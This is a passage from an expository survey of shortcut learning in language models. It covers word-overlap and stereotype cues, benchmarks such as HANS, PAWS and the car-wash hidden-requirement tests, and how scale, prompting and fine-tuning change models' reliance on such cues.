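| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 |

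Larger models and longer training both lowered the score for reliance on word overlap, while MNLI accuracy barely changed. But a low score doesn't always mean a model has learned the task. After six passes through the training data, RoBERTa-large answered about 96% of the examples correctly. BERT-base averaged only about 53% over the two halves of the test, so it had mostly stopped relying on overlap without learning what to use instead.

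PAWS was again much harder. After six passes through QQP, RoBERTa-large had a HEUR score of 70.9, slightly worse than the smaller RoBERTa-base's 68.2.

### What fine-tuning can bring back

A prompted model gets the task as text, often with a few worked examples, and its parameters don't change, so it can't pick up a cue from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) gave code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, 16 random examples from MNLI or QQP. It scored 73.7% on PAWS, where the fine-tuned models had scored about 40%. Prompting and size alone can't explain the higher score, because an earlier version with 175 billion parameters scored 42.4% when prompted with the same number of examples.

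GPT-3 scored 75.3% on HANS, only 2.3 points below its MNLI score. This small gap makes GPT-3 look more robust than it is. RoBERTa-large scored higher on both datasets, and HANS and MNLI scores aren't directly comparable because HANS has two labels and MNLI has three. When the cue pointed to the wrong label, GPT-3 was right on 96.9% of pairs for lexical overlap, but on only 53.7% for the subsequence heuristic and 42.2% for the constituent heuristic. When the cue pointed to the correct label, it scored between 84% and 88% for all three.

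In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa-large with no training on the task, and again after fine-tuning it on 512 examples per label. For the first test, they put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the missing word. QQP scores are F1.

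| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the model's performance on both tasks but worsened it on both challenge sets. Its median accuracy fell below 10% on pairs where the lexical-overlap cue conflicts with the correct label.

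Utama and colleagues describe this as forgetting. Pre-training had taught the model something about word order, but almost nothing in the small training set required it. At the rate Tu and colleagues found, 1,536 random MNLI examples would include about three that contradict the cue. The penalty in the last row discourages the parameters θ from moving away from their pre-trained values θ*:

L = α · L_FT + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

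L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and α and λ set the strength of the penalty. Fine-tuning with the penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS and 7.5 of the 22.2 lost on PAWS. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the PAWS loss unexplained.

This seems to conflict with the finding that longer fine-tuning helps, but the amount of data differs. RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on all of MNLI scored 77.1% on HANS, well above the prompted model. A small training set can apparently introduce the shortcut, and weakening it takes hundreds of counterexamples. Large models face the same risk whenever developers fine-tune them on narrow data. For example, fine-tuning models to resist prompt attacks left them ignoring the second of two questions.

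### Cues inside the prompt

The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes shortcuts a model already has from those it picks up, without further training, from the examples in a prompt.

Si and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could tell which of two people a pronoun refers to. In some sentences the correct answer fits a gender stereotype about an occupation, and in others it goes against one. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy on sentences that require knowledge of the world to resolve, which are the harder type.

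| The 16 examples in the prompt | Answer fits the stereotype | Answer goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced mix | 89.2% | 81.1% |
| All fit the stereotype | 93.4% | 42.4% |
| All go against it | 50.8% | 80.8% |

The model can also pick up a different cue from the one the experimenter had in mind. Another test asked questions about people that the text didn't answer, so the right response was that the answer couldn't be determined. GPT-3 was right 2.6% of the time when given eight examples that all had the stereotyped answer, and 2.5% when given eight that all went against the stereotype. In both cases it evidently learned from the examples to name somebody, and its answers leaned towards the stereotype by almost the same amount.

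An instruction to avoid stereotypes and choose the "unknown" option when information was missing raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 2.6% to 96.6%, but cut accuracy on answerable ones from 97.3% to 51.5%.

Song and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were more prone to both kinds of shortcut. One explanation is that larger models are better at learning new rules from a few examples, including rules based on cues.

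### Chat models of 2023 and 2024

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and several open models on MNLI, on the three parts of HANS, and on MNLI pairs with added negations, added filler or a biblical style. Some scores fell by more than 40 points. The largest drop they highlight was for GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 61.7% on MNLI to 9.3% on the cue-conflicting pairs in the constituent part of HANS. MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so it is better to compare the two halves of HANS with each other. The table gives accuracy on the cue-agreeing half, then the cue-conflicting half.

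| Model and prompt | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no examples | 56.7% | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, three MNLI examples | 61.7% | 93.3 / 38.7 | 91.3 / 23.3 | 96.7 / 9.3 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 85.6% | 96.7 / 100 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 62.2% | 84.3 / 89.2 | 88.3 / 48.3 | 79.0 / 40.1 |
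| Llama 3 70B, no examples | 74.5% | 94.3 / 96.8 | 99.7 / 39.9 | 83.9 / 11.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning step by step | 79.0% | 79.2 / 99.1 | 93.9 / 58.2 | 48.5 / 71.6 |

The 9.3% probably doesn't come from a cue the model learned from the prompt, since three random examples can hardly show that overlap goes with entailment. Without examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered "neutral" too often on MNLI. HANS counts "neutral" as non-entailment, so this tendency made the model look more robust than it was. The examples seem to have made it more likely to answer "entailment" on all inputs.

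Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on cue-conflicting constituent pairs from 11.1% to 71.6%, but lowered it by 35 points on the cue-agreeing ones. The average of the two rose only from 47.5% to about 60%.

To test reliance on negation, Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often, as a model that relies on negation would. But accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when they instead added phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", repeated five times. Odd text alone may therefore explain much of the drop.

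### Shared words in internal representations

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Rizwan, Haider and colleagues examined models' internals rather than their answers. They used older models, from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning, and two models built to measure similarity of meaning, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B.

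Each test item has three texts: an anchor a, a paraphrase p, and a distractor d that reuses the anchor's words but changes the meaning. For "the dog chased the cat", the paraphrase might be "the cat fled with the dog behind it" and the distractor "the cat chased the dog". A layer of the network succeeds if

dist(a, p) < min{dist(a, d), dist(p, d)}

where dist is the distance between two texts' internal representations. Random distances would succeed a third of the time.

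Failures occurred at every depth and were most common in the middle layers. Instruction tuning helped mainly in the later layers. The two similarity models were almost perfect when the distractor swapped a name, but did poorly when it changed a colour, a size or who did what to whom.

As with the debiased BERT models, a representation that reflects shared words doesn't necessarily lead to wrong answers. The result matters more when software uses the representations directly. BERTScore, an automatic measure of summary quality, rated a text that merely reused a document's words at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses a model's word probabilities instead, did so in 20%.

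### Models released in 2026

Recent tests mostly use a different cue. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The cue is the short distance, which usually does favour walking. *BrainBench* (2026) attributes such mistakes to a pattern learned from millions of examples. This is plausible, but *BrainBench* assumes that the training data contain the cue (premise 1) and doesn't measure whether they do.

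Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model would also answer "drive" if it simply favored the cautious option. They wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. The table gives accuracy for the five 2026 models among the ten they tested, and for two from 2025.

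| Model | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 99% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 99% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 100% | 82% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 99% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 92% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 96% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 80% | 61% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% |

The cue seldom misled the 2026 models on these questions. More often, they assumed a requirement that didn't exist. They did worst on the car-wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. In a broader set of 500 questions, 14 models averaged 61.5% on that type and between 82% and 93% on the others.

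Li and colleagues also varied the distance and measured the log odds of "walk" over "drive" in seven open models. The car-wash requirement lowered the log odds by roughly the same amount at every distance, so its effect added to that of the distance cue, much as the effect of meaning did in the worked example at the start. GPT-OSS-120B (2025) correctly answered "drive" mainly because its preference for walking was weak. Its log odds were only 0.9 even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, and the car-wash requirement subtracted about 2.5.

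Models score much lower on another benchmark. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tests them on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but look like calculation problems because they are full of numbers, such as a plan to carry water with a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 detected the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 14.4%. Models failed more often when requests contained more numbers.

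Wu and colleagues kept the requests a strong model had failed and rewrote the ones it passed, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first of ten models on the paired questions but tenth of twelve on this test, which suggests the two tests measure rather different things.

Training can still teach a model to rely on a simple lexical cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (September 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that could search the web or run code. During training, a meaningless tag was added to factual questions, for which searching was the right choice. When the tag later appeared in maths problems, needless searches rose by 39.2 points on one test set and 19.9 on another. A similar tag for running code had almost no effect on one factual test set and a small effect on another. The agent had improved at the factual questions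 during training but hardly at the maths, so it may have had little chance to learn to associate the second tag with running code.

### Less reliance, subtler cues or outdated tests

The objection about size mixes up three claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The claim that larger models rely less on a given cue is well supported for lexical overlap on HANS, from BERT-base through RoBERTa-large to GPT-4. It also fits the results of *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), which tested whether 14 models confuse a valid argument with a believable conclusion. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, and the best, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so whether or not the conclusion was believable.

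But larger models don't always resist these cues better. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models on instruction data with a planted correlation. With DPO, raising the correlation's level from 10% to 90% lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 4.2 points, the 8-billion model's by 3.2 and the 3-billion model's by 1.6.

Another claim is that larger models rely on subtler cues. Testing this requires measuring the same subtle cue in small and large models, and the Llama 3 results come closest to doing so. Lexical overlap misled neither the 8B nor the 70B model, but the gap between pairs that agree with the narrower constituent heuristic and pairs that conflict with it grew from 39 points at 8B to 73 at 70B. This comparison covers only two models, and asking the 70B model to reason step by step reversed its gap.

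Small models also use subtle cues. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT-base with a product of experts to correct for different lists of cues. On the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS where the cue conflicts with the correct label, accuracy was 9.5% with ordinary training, 40.1% after correcting for single words, and 54.3% after correcting for patterns that combine both sentences. The last figure varied by about 19 points between runs, so the size of the extra gain is uncertain.

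The claim that tests built for old cues no longer detect reliance on them is partly true for lexical overlap on HANS. GPT-4 scored 100% on the pairs where this cue points to the wrong answer, which leaves no errors to measure. HANS has also been public since 2019, so newer models may have trained on it. Yet its constituent pairs still exposed large gaps in GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3. A test can also miss reliance if it includes only one type of question. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden requirement but did not improve its ability to tell when the requirement applied.

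None of these studies tested a model released in 2026 on HANS or PAWS, so they don't show whether current models still rely on word overlap.
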